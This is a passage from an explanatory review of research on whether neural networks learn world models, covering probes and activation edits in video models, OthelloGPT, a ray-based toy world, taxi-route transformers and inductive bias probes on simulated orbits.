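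*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to probe every layer of two families of models. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels. Neither is given labels about physics. In the first layers of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was at chance, about 50 percent. About a third of the way through the network, it jumped to between 85 and 95 percent. The jump came at a similar relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 didn't show it reliably. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined toward the output.

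The jump could come from the model representing whether things change smoothly, rather than anything about gravity or collisions. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improve at about the same depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying images show no such jump. A vanishing object and a shuffled frame both break the continuity of the video, so representing smooth change could be enough to pass both tests.

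To look for specific variables, Joseph and colleagues made 392 clips of a single ball crossing a frictionless floor in eight directions at seven speeds. Speed could be decoded from the earliest layers, but direction could be decoded reliably only from the depth at which possible and impossible videos became distinguishable. They then compared the models with what one might expect of a physics engine.

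| Expectation for a physics engine | Finding |
|---|---|
| It derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| It stores motion as horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction describe the activity better |
| It uses the same motion variables for different tasks | The activity encodes motion direction and physical possibility almost separately |
| It stores each variable compactly | Motion direction takes up dozens of dimensions |
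| It keeps a separate record for each object | Motion direction is readable from patches across the whole frame |

The acceleration result is the weakest evidence against an engine. A game engine usually works the other way round, calculating acceleration from forces and then using it to update velocity. The test clips also don't separate acceleration from velocity well. In the acceleration clips, the ball always started at rest and accelerated steadily for two-thirds of a second, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration (2 m/s at 6 m/s², 3 m/s at 9 m/s²). A probe that read only average velocity would therefore have predicted acceleration perfectly. Clips with different starting speeds would avoid this problem.

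The choice of coordinates matters even less. A simulator can represent the same velocity as 4 m/s to the right and 3 m/s upward, or as 5 m/s at about 37 degrees above horizontal.

The difficulty of decoding individual objects' motion could be more serious. To predict a collision, a simulator has to represent which object is moving which way. Clips with one ball can't test this, because there is no other object to confuse it with. Joseph and colleagues also probed videos with several objects. Direction again became easier to decode at the same depth, but probes recovered individual objects' velocities poorly, with R² no higher than about 0.35. This could mean that the model doesn't preserve which motion belongs to which object, or that it does so in a form a linear probe can't read.

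To measure how compactly the model stores a variable, the researchers trained a probe to read it, removed the part of the activity that the probe used, and repeated this until no probe could read the variable. Motion direction took 40 to 50 rounds, and physical possibility about 20. Changing the activity along a single probe's axis hardly affected the decoded direction, which stayed more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along all the axes together brought the error below half a degree. This shows redundancy more than the absence of a state variable, since many redundant signals can represent one variable. Brains also spread the direction of motion over many neurons, each with its own preferred direction, and individual units in V-JEPA 2 have similar preferences. The change in decoded direction is also weak evidence of what the model would go on to predict, because it was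 measured with another probe.

### Does separate mean unused?

The finding that motion direction and possibility are almost separate is the most important of the five, because the main reason to expect a simulator to cope with new situations is that it uses one variable for many judgments. Each layer of the large V-JEPA 2 model has 1,024 dimensions, and the probes for direction occupy 136 of them at the layer where direction becomes readable. If the probes for possibility were oriented at random, an average of 13.3 percent (136/1,024) of what they read would lie within those 136 dimensions. The actual figure was 12.9 percent, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model does not reuse direction to judge possibility.

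That doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator could produce the same result. Suppose a simulator has three units. Two store the ball's direction, and the third stores the gap between the ball's predicted and observed positions. The simulator needs the direction to predict the position, but a probe for direction would read only the first two units and a probe for possibility only the third, so the overlap would be zero. There is also no reason for a verdict of "impossible" to resemble a particular direction, since balls can vanish while rolling left or right.

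Another experiment in the study gives better evidence for separation. At the depth of the jump, Joseph and colleagues blocked the model's attention to nearby patches of the video. Blocking attention only in space barely changed the R² for motion direction, from 0.97 to 0.95, but lowered accuracy on possible and impossible videos from 78.3 to 67.2 percent. Blocking attention to patches nearby in both space and time lowered the R² for direction to 0.14, but accuracy fell only a little further, to 61.7 percent. The remaining accuracy doesn't seem to depend on a linearly readable direction. However, blocking attention disrupts many things at once, and a model that has lost most of its ability to judge possibility may be relying on a cruder cue than it normally would.

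A simulator also doesn't need variables that people can recognize. Suppose a rule F advances a state s to F(s) at the next moment. One can store the state in scrambled form as z = g(s), where g is any reversible transformation. The rule that takes z to g(F(g⁻¹(z))) then runs the same simulation, and every step still represents a possible state of the world. The results therefore count against a simulator with compact, separately labeled variables like those in a game engine's code, but not against simulators in general.

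The probes read V-JEPA 2's encoder, which turns the video into a representation. If the model does anything like simulation, it may do so in its predictor, which forecasts the representation of missing or future parts. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on the output of individual layers. Even the first layer, from which a probe could read almost nothing about whether an event was possible, gave good results on a test of surprising events. The researchers think this is because the predictor itself learned from the representation.

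Joseph and colleagues interpret their results as favoring heuristic accounts of intuitive physics. This conclusion is too strong, because a variable spread over many units isn't a narrow rule. But they found no evidence of a simulator either, and nobody has shown that V-JEPA 2 advances its representation from one moment to the next.

### Other models and stronger probes

Two studies from June 2026 suggest that rankings of video models depend heavily on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE with LTX-Video, a video generator. They used linear probes and an attentive probe, a small network that can compare different moments of the video before making a prediction.

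They also scored the probes strictly. In MVP, which has more natural videos, a probe gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both clips correctly, so random guessing would score 25 percent. In IntPhys2, which has synthetic scenes, each group contains two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe must score both possible clips higher than both impossible ones. A random ranking would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

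| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |

With linear probes, LTX-Video scores slightly higher than the other two models on both collections, but with attentive probes it comes last on both. V-JEPA's score on the natural videos doubles with the attentive probe. V-JEPA may represent plausibility in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or the attentive probe may learn to compute plausibility from simpler information about motion. Probably both are true to some extent, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

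Punzo and colleagues could decode physical information best at intermediate to late depths. They probed only four depths per model, so they could have missed a sharp jump. For V-JEPA 2, the last layer gave the best result in five of the six combinations of probe and video collection. This doesn't fit well with the decline toward the output that Joseph and colleagues saw. The two studies used different videos, so the decline may be specific to the older collection.

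Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Each step refines the whole clip at once, producing a less noisy version of the entire event rather than its next moment, so the sequence of steps is not a simulation.

To find out what such a model represents about a real video, the researchers ran the process backward. At each step, the model calculates a velocity v, which says how to change the current version Z of the clip to make it less noisy. Going backward means subtracting this change:

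Z(earlier) = Z(later) − Δt × v(Z(later))

After 100 such steps, the real video has become noise, and the researchers have recorded the model's activity along the way. Linear probes on this activity could tell possible from impossible clips. One of the models, WAN, averaged 81.3 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2.

The comparison is less favorable to diffusion models than it seems, because the researchers averaged scores over all layers. According to Joseph and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 scores near chance in the first third of its layers. A model that scores 50 percent in those layers and 82 percent in the rest averages 71 percent, even though its later layers are as informative as WAN's average layer. Comparing the models' best layers would be a fairer way to find out what each model represents at all.

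Linear probes on the compressed video that goes into the diffusion model performed at chance. This input must still contain the physical information, since the model has no other source for what happens in that clip. The model must be converting the information into a form that a linear probe can read. Esmati and colleagues' statement that the physical signal is absent from the input and emerges inside the model is therefore not strictly correct. The conversion is still interesting, because training only required the model to remove noise.

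The researchers also probed for state variables in clips of a ball flying along a curved path. They could decode the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three models, with an R² of at least 0.99, and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99. However, each clip shows the whole flight, so the models didn't have to predict anything. These results show that the models represent part of the state, but not necessarily the dynamics. The same kinds of generator still produce physically wrong videos, and the layers that are easiest to decode aren't the ones where adding noise most reduces a new video's plausibility.

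### Reuse in brains and in networks

In both brains and video models, a readout for one variable can work across superficial changes, so the two are more alike than the contrast between a "unified world model" and "task-specific" representations suggests. The monkeys' readout for a visible ball also worked for a hidden one, and the human patterns for unstable objects resembled those for unstable people. In V-JEPA 2, a probe trained to read motion direction in one half of the frame works in the other half, but only from the depth of the jump onward. Training on moving scenes may help readouts generalize, since image-recognition networks showed no comparable generalization for stability.

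The results seem to disagree because the studies used different tests. The human studies of mass and stability tested whether one variable has the same form in different scenes, while Joseph and colleagues tested whether two variables share the same part of the activity. A person's brain might well fail the second test, with separate patterns for "moving left" and "about to fall". V-JEPA 2 might pass the first, but nobody has trained a probe on its activity for toppling objects and tested it on toppling people.

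Neither test shows whether one stored value serves several judgments, as a simulator's estimate of gravity would. The recordings of Bougou and colleagues come closest, because many neurons responded more strongly to physics both when the participant judged towers and when he watched everyday physical events. A decoder trained to tell tower judgments from color judgments could also tell physical videos from social ones, with up to 92 percent accuracy. But it decoded only whether a task or video involved physics, not a quantity such as mass or speed. A more direct test would teach people that an unfamiliar object is heavier than it looks, then check whether the decoded mass changes both when they predict a collision and when they judge whether the object will tip a balance beam.

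## Does a network use the state that can be decoded from it?

A probe can decode a variable that the network doesn't use, so researchers also run interventions, in which they change the network's activity and check whether the output changes as expected. The best-studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello, because the game's rules determine exactly which outputs are correct after any change.

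### A game reduced to a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs change color. For example, if white has discs on B4 and C4 and black has one on D4, black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black.

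In Othello, a disc can change color several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. Someone who hears only "E3, D3, C5" has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal next. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are far too many possible games to memorize. This makes Othello a convenient test of whether a network given only a sequence of symbols learns anything about what the symbols describe.

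Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it no information about the board, not even that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They trained another network without the games that open with C5, which are a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorized games can't explain the result.

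The researchers then trained small nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

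Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had done badly. The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's, so a probe for "black" has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were right about 99.5 percent of the time. Adding a probe's direction to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later extended the question to seven families of language models.

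The board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be using a simpler rule about which squares are empty or surrounded. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its moves as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rule.

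Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a clearer gap between decoding and use. They could also decode the board from a network with a single layer, but editing it didn't produce the right changes in the predicted moves. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were most accurate. The network may have finished using the board before those last two layers, so the failed edits there don't show that it never used the board. But the one-layer network has no later layers that could use the board after computing it.

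### A board computed by many rules

These experiments show that the larger network has an internal board and uses it, but they don't show how it works out the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes a search for the individual rules involved. One rule is roughly that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs".

In the example above, the rule is right. Black has just played A4, white is about to move, and the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are all black. Now suppose D4 had also been white before the move, and black's move was legal because it trapped discs in column A. Nothing in row 4 changes color, so the three discs are still white, but the rule marks them as black. When the rule is wrong like this, the network usually still gets B4 and C4 right, but only in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake.

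Many unreliable rules can together give a reliable answer. Suppose 25 rules vote on who owns a square, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 99.96 percent of the time. This is only a rough picture, because in a real network the rules have different weights and some of their errors coincide. Such a system might fail on unusual kinds of positions. If each rule is right only 40 percent of the time on them, the majority is right about 15 percent of the time, and adding more rules of the same quality lowers that further.

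The network also seems to use rules for much of the step from the board to the legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs makes a move legal, such as two opposing discs followed by one's own. The students found units in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each unit. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7).

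Singh and colleagues then disabled the units for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and tested positions where only that pattern made a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of these positions, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most positions the move's probability didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding legal moves. They also cite evidence of a more general mechanism that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next and doesn't consist of local rules.

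Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe something similar in four language models that answered problems like 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. One unit in Llama 3 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all 31 numbers in that range more likely answers. If a hypothetical second unit favored answers ending in 8 and a hypothetical third favored answers between 155 and 165, only 158 would be favored by all three. The researchers did find units for ranges and for properties such as being even.

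About 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough for the model to do one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers could classify 91 percent of these units as heuristics. Disabling all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. The model still solved some of these problems, partly because other heuristics also supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it still had relevant heuristics, but they supported the right answer slightly less than when it was correct.

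The arithmetic result may not apply to all language models. Llama 3 represents any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily subtract digit by digit as people do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Also, a model that writes out its steps can follow a procedure that it doesn't carry out in a single pass.

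### Changing the rules of the game

To study what determines whether a network uses a board that can be decoded from it, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network and its training the same and changed only the environment. Their criterion for use is editability, which they test by changing the state in an ordinary simulator, making a matching change to the network's activity, and checking whether the network's next prediction agrees with the simulator's.

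They tried three ways of editing. The first pushes the activity z along the directions of a linear probe:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − ŝ)

Here ŝ is the state that the probe decodes, s* is the target state, W⁺ converts a change in the decoded state into the smallest change in activity that would produce it, and α scales that change in activity. The second method, gradient steering, adjusts the activity in many small steps until a nonlinear probe decodes the target state, much as Li and colleagues did. The third method, an inverse map, trains a small network g to predict one layer's activity from the simulator's state, then replaces all of that layer's activity with z* = g(s*). All three methods are trained only on ordinary pairs of states and activity, without examples of successful edits.

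The main score, the Edit Index, compares two errors, measured on the part of the output that should change:

Edit Index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited)

Here d_unedited is the distance between the network's prediction and what would have happened without the edit, and d_edited is the distance between the prediction and what should happen after the edit. If d_unedited is three times d_edited, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and one that changes nothing scores close to −1. The researchers count an edit as successful if it scores at least +0.4 and reduces the error over the whole output by at least a quarter.

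The experiment used four versions of Othello. Two keep the standard rule for placing discs, and two allow a disc on any empty square next to one of the player's own discs. In each pair, trapped discs flip in one version and keep their color in the other. The probe's score in the table is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than always guessing each square's most common content.

| Rules | Linear probe's score | Push along probe | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
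|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard placement, discs flip | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board could be decoded perfectly in the one version where every edit failed completely. In that version, each square always gets the same color, so every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. The network can predict legal moves from which squares are occupied, and no training game shows what would follow if a disc had the other color. Similarly, nothing in the training of the robot that always found the red bucket on the left separated color from location.

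The third version is more complicated because its legal moves do depend on color. Without flipping, the number of discs of each color follows from the number of moves, so changing one disc always produces an impossible board. When Brodjian and colleagues instead changed one black and one white disc and the resulting board was possible, the inverse map scored +0.88, but both probe-based methods still failed. An inverse map trained on positions after move 20 only could also edit single discs, scoring +0.86, but it failed whenever it was the other player's turn. The network apparently does represent color, but not in a form that works throughout the game. Impossible boards can't fully explain the failed edits, since edits to standard Othello worked equally well on possible and impossible boards.

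*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) suggests that adjacent placement doesn't by itself prevent editing. The researchers trained single networks on two games at once. One game also lets players place discs next to their own, but removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Editing the board with linear probes worked in this game, and probes trained on standard Othello worked nearly as well. Perhaps removing discs makes the history matter more than rare flips do. Learning standard Othello at the same time may also have helped, and the researchers edited all eight layers at once, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

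### Two discs and a fan of rays

Othello has distinct squares and turns, unlike the motion of a rolling ball, so Brodjian and colleagues built Rayworld, a flat world in which two discs move at constant velocity in front of an observer. The observer sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits none. Each frame is a row of these 128 values, and the network has to predict the next row. The simulator's state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc in two dimensions. An edit moves one disc to a random new place.

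A linear probe recovered the state well, with a score of 0.87, and a nonlinear probe scored 0.97. But pushing the network's activations along the linear probe's direction gave an Edit Index of −0.10, and gradient steering gave −0.16. The push changed the probe's reading to exactly the right position, but the predicted frame hardly changed. The high decoding scores are also weak evidence of what the network had learned, because a nonlinear probe scored 0.945 on an untrained network. Most of the information was already in the frames, so the probe could extract it even when the network had not been trained.

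The inverse map succeeded where the probes failed, with an Edit Index of +0.59. The researchers think the map writes a rough picture of the next frame into the network, so its success may not mean that the network has a state the probes missed. When they passed each layer's activity straight to the output, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer, where the inverse map also starts to work well. Most of the frame was there after the fifth, where the map's scores level off. They also trained a network of the same size as the map to draw the next frame directly from the discs' positions, without the transformer, and it scored +0.61. The inverse map may therefore be turning positions into a picture mostly by itself, which makes its success only weak evidence that the transformer can use positions.

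In standard Othello, by contrast, edits with the inverse map work only after the fourth and fifth layers. Preventing the last two layers from attending to earlier moves barely affects the network's predictions, so the network apparently has the information it needs from those moves by then. It seems to combine the moves into a board state about halfway through its layers and calculate the legal moves from that. This also explains why Hazineh and colleagues could decode the board in the last layers but could not change the predicted moves by editing it there.

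Steering worked better when the researchers described a disc's position by how it looks to the observer instead of by its coordinates. Gradient steering reached +0.60 with only five rays and categories based on which rays a disc covers. The network seems to use the discs' appearance more than their positions in the world. It could predict the next frame by shifting recent frames along, since the discs move in straight lines at constant speed.

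### What prediction requires

Brodjian and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u

where u stands for future inputs that come from outside, such as the direction in which someone will point a camera. If two histories never lead to different futures, a network can treat them as the same without making worse predictions.

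For example, a network trained only on throws from the low table on Earth can predict the landing place from the ball's speed alone, so training does not push it to represent height or gravity. If training includes tables of different heights, two throws at the same speed can land in different places, so the network's summary has to include height.

On this account, the network has to track the board under the standard rules of Othello because few simpler summaries would predict legal moves equally well. If discs are not flipped and placement is standard, a list of occupied squares is enough to predict them. For Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the network can predict well from a summary coarser than the discs' positions and velocities.

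The theory also implies that a network's state can be made more like a simulator's by increasing the number of inputs that might come next. Each added input is another condition that two histories must meet to count as the same, so the summary can become more detailed but never less. The researchers tested this in a version of Rayworld with eight rays and a viewpoint that changed with every frame. The network had to compute its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, and then draw the next frame from that state alone. The Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pushing along the linear probe, and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller and the edits still didn't count as successful.

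When the network could access earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the benefit disappeared, and the two scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. Brodjian and colleagues had expected this, because the network no longer had to prepare for unknown viewpoints. But the successful version differed from ordinary Rayworld both in having an unpredictable viewpoint and in having to pass everything through a single state. Testing a network with the same bottleneck and a fixed viewpoint would show how much each difference contributed.

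Another version of Rayworld fits the theory less easily. Each frame showed the network the discs from five fixed positions around an arena. Together these views determine where the discs are, so the smallest sufficient summary should be close to the simulator's state. Linear probes read the state almost perfectly, at 0.98, but both ways of steering with probes still failed. The researchers reply that this network, too, never has to prepare for an unknown viewpoint. They may be right, but the causal state specifies only what information a network has to keep, not how the network must represent it. A few recent frames can contain the same information as the positions and velocities, and a transformer can attend to those frames again at every step.

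Researchers therefore can't assume that a network has a simulator-like state just because its training environment has one. The training task has to require that state, and probably also has to rule out simpler substitutes. The Pong networks, for instance, played well without keeping an easily readable record of the hidden ball. Networks can retain more than they need, but if a new task depends on a variable that the old one never required, such as the color of a disc in the checkerboard game, the network may have no record of it. This suggests that training on many possible questions or actions prepares a network for new tasks better than training on more examples of the same question.

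### Is a board made of heuristics a world model?

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can translate its activity into a simplified description of the world. They count the model as learned only if no equally simple function can get the same description directly from the input. They treat whether the network's output depends on the model as a separate question. Their definition covers states but not how they change.

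By these criteria, the board in standard Othello is a learned world model that the network uses, regardless of how the network computes it. In the checkerboard version, the board doesn't count as learned, because a linear probe can decode it perfectly from the list of moves.

Many local rules can also amount to a general procedure. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves makes a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a computer made them all at once. All 1,036 patterns follow from one short description of how discs trap one another. A network with a unit for every pattern would identify the legal moves correctly on any board, including boards that no game could produce. This may be why the edits to impossible boards worked so well.

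However, the network doesn't simulate the game by advancing the board one move at a time. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't compute every board from the one before it. Rayworld shows the same limitation. After a successful edit with the inverse map, the Edit Index was +0.61 for the next frame but −0.63 one frame later, because the network had gone back to the original frames and put the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames to match it.

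*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* argues that a board computed by heuristics isn't abstract, because the network couldn't adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board. It couldn't, but it doesn't even have tokens for the extra squares, so this would be a harsh test of its understanding of the original board. Changing the rules on the same board is a fairer test, and it has produced some evidence of abstraction. Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on two games represents both boards in much the same way, and that the representations differ mainly where the rules conflict. When they gave the squares different names in the second game, the two representations still matched almost exactly after a rotation. But these networks had been trained on both games. The inductive bias probe tests more directly whether a network would use its board in a game it hasn't played, by examining what a trained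 network assumes when it learns a new task from little data.

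## Transfer tests on models of orbits, maps and board games

Editing an Othello network's internal representation of the board can show that the network uses that representation to play, but not that it would use it for other tasks. A transfer test gives a trained network a new task that depends on the same state, such as judging which player has more discs, and measures how much of its earlier learning carries over. The best-known transfer tests followed a study of taxi routes, in which networks gave almost perfect directions but often couldn't handle detours.

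### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed the origin, the destination and the direction of every turn in order, such as "north, northwest, east". The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks.

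Nearly all the turns that the networks predicted on new rides were legal, but this is weaker evidence of an internal map than it seems. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move without keeping track of the board, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Two different positions may allow the same moves until much later in the game, so a good test has to use longer sequences of moves.

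The researchers measured compression by taking two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, and checking whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. They measured distinction by taking routes that ended in different situations and checking whether the network recognized continuations that were legal after only one of them. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

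| Training rides | Compression (perfect: 1) | Distinction, recall (perfect: 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They applied the same measures to two Othello networks. The network trained on random legal games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Random data may help because they reach the same state in many different ways. The scores depend on a threshold, since a network counts as accepting a turn only if it gives the turn a probability above 1 percent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*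 (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial move sequences and avoids such thresholds.

The random-walk network had also seen its training data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network for six passes over the same walks. Its compression score was 0.65, and 85 percent of its routes were valid when random detours were frequent. A network also trained to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next turn scored 0.71 and 95 percent.

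The impossible map poorly represented what the network had learned. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could decode 99.6 percent of the intersections from the random-walk network's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. They could also predict with 89 percent accuracy which intersection a given turn would lead to. When they edited the activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, the network's next turn usually suited the new position.

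According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns mostly because it fails to track its position. This often happens on rides that have lasted at least 60 turns and are at least 20 turns from the destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the rides used to draw the map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate with detours from 63 to 72 percent. A network can therefore have an accurate map and still fail in unfamiliar situations. In the network trained on shortest routes, however, only 12.7 percent of intersections met the same decoding standard, so its map was poor.

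### What a learner assumes

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible tasks. A method that does well on some tasks must therefore favor certain functions over others, a preference called its inductive bias. If a network has learned a world model, it should favor functions that depend on the state of that world.

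Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into the inductive bias probe. The probes in earlier sections read a variable from a network's activity, but this one fine-tunes a trained network, continuing its training on a few examples of a small new task. The researchers repeat this for many tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the resulting predictions. They check only whether the predictions follow the state, not whether they are right, because a few examples are compatible with several answers.

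One of their worlds is a line with five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. For each new task, the researchers randomly label every position 0 or 1, and the network learns from 100 labeled sequences. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) if x and x′ lead to the same state)

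D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) if x and x′ lead to different states)

where m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for sequence x, and the probabilities are averages over pairs of sequences and over tasks. R-IB measures whether the network treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB whether it treats sequences with different states differently.

A learner that tracks position always gives the same label to "right" and "right, right, left". Its labels for "right" and "right, right" differ in only half the tasks, because two random labels match half the time. The researchers rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative one is 0. For sequences that end at positions 2, 3 or 4, three hypothetical learners would score as follows.

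| What the learner goes by | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The walker's position | 1 | 1 |
| Which steps are legal next | 1 | 0 |
| A random guess for each sequence | 0 | 1 |

From positions 2, 3 and 4 the walker can step either way, so a learner that relies only on which steps are legal can't tell these positions apart. Either measure alone would give one of the two bad learners a perfect score.

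### Accurate orbits, poor forces

For a test with real physics, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) to predict the next positions. Its R² on new orbits was above 0.9999. A rule that repeats the last position would get about 0.998, because planets move little between observations, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller.

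In Newton's theory, the star pulls on a planet with a force of

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

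The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict force, using the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and a program searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The researchers did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple learner that received the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

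The experiment shows that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. It doesn't show that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues conclude. All five samples came from one network's predictions on one test set, and if no short formula fits those predictions, the search will probably find a different bad formula each time. Three of the five formulas are cosines of a sine or cosine, which always lie between 0.54 and 1, so they give nearly the same force everywhere.

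The comparison with the simple learner is also uneven, because that learner received the masses and the network saw only positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the strength of the force from the orbit alone. The researchers compensated by revealing the force at two points on every test orbit, but the network still had to infer the information about mass from those points, while the simple learner received it directly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. That network's formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although the force in it does grow with one mass and shrink with distance.

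### Boards that allow the same moves

On the line and in Othello, almost every move the trained networks predicted was legal, but their scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower. The table includes a transformer with no training before the new tasks; an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from step to step; and Mamba-2, a newer design that also updates a memory.

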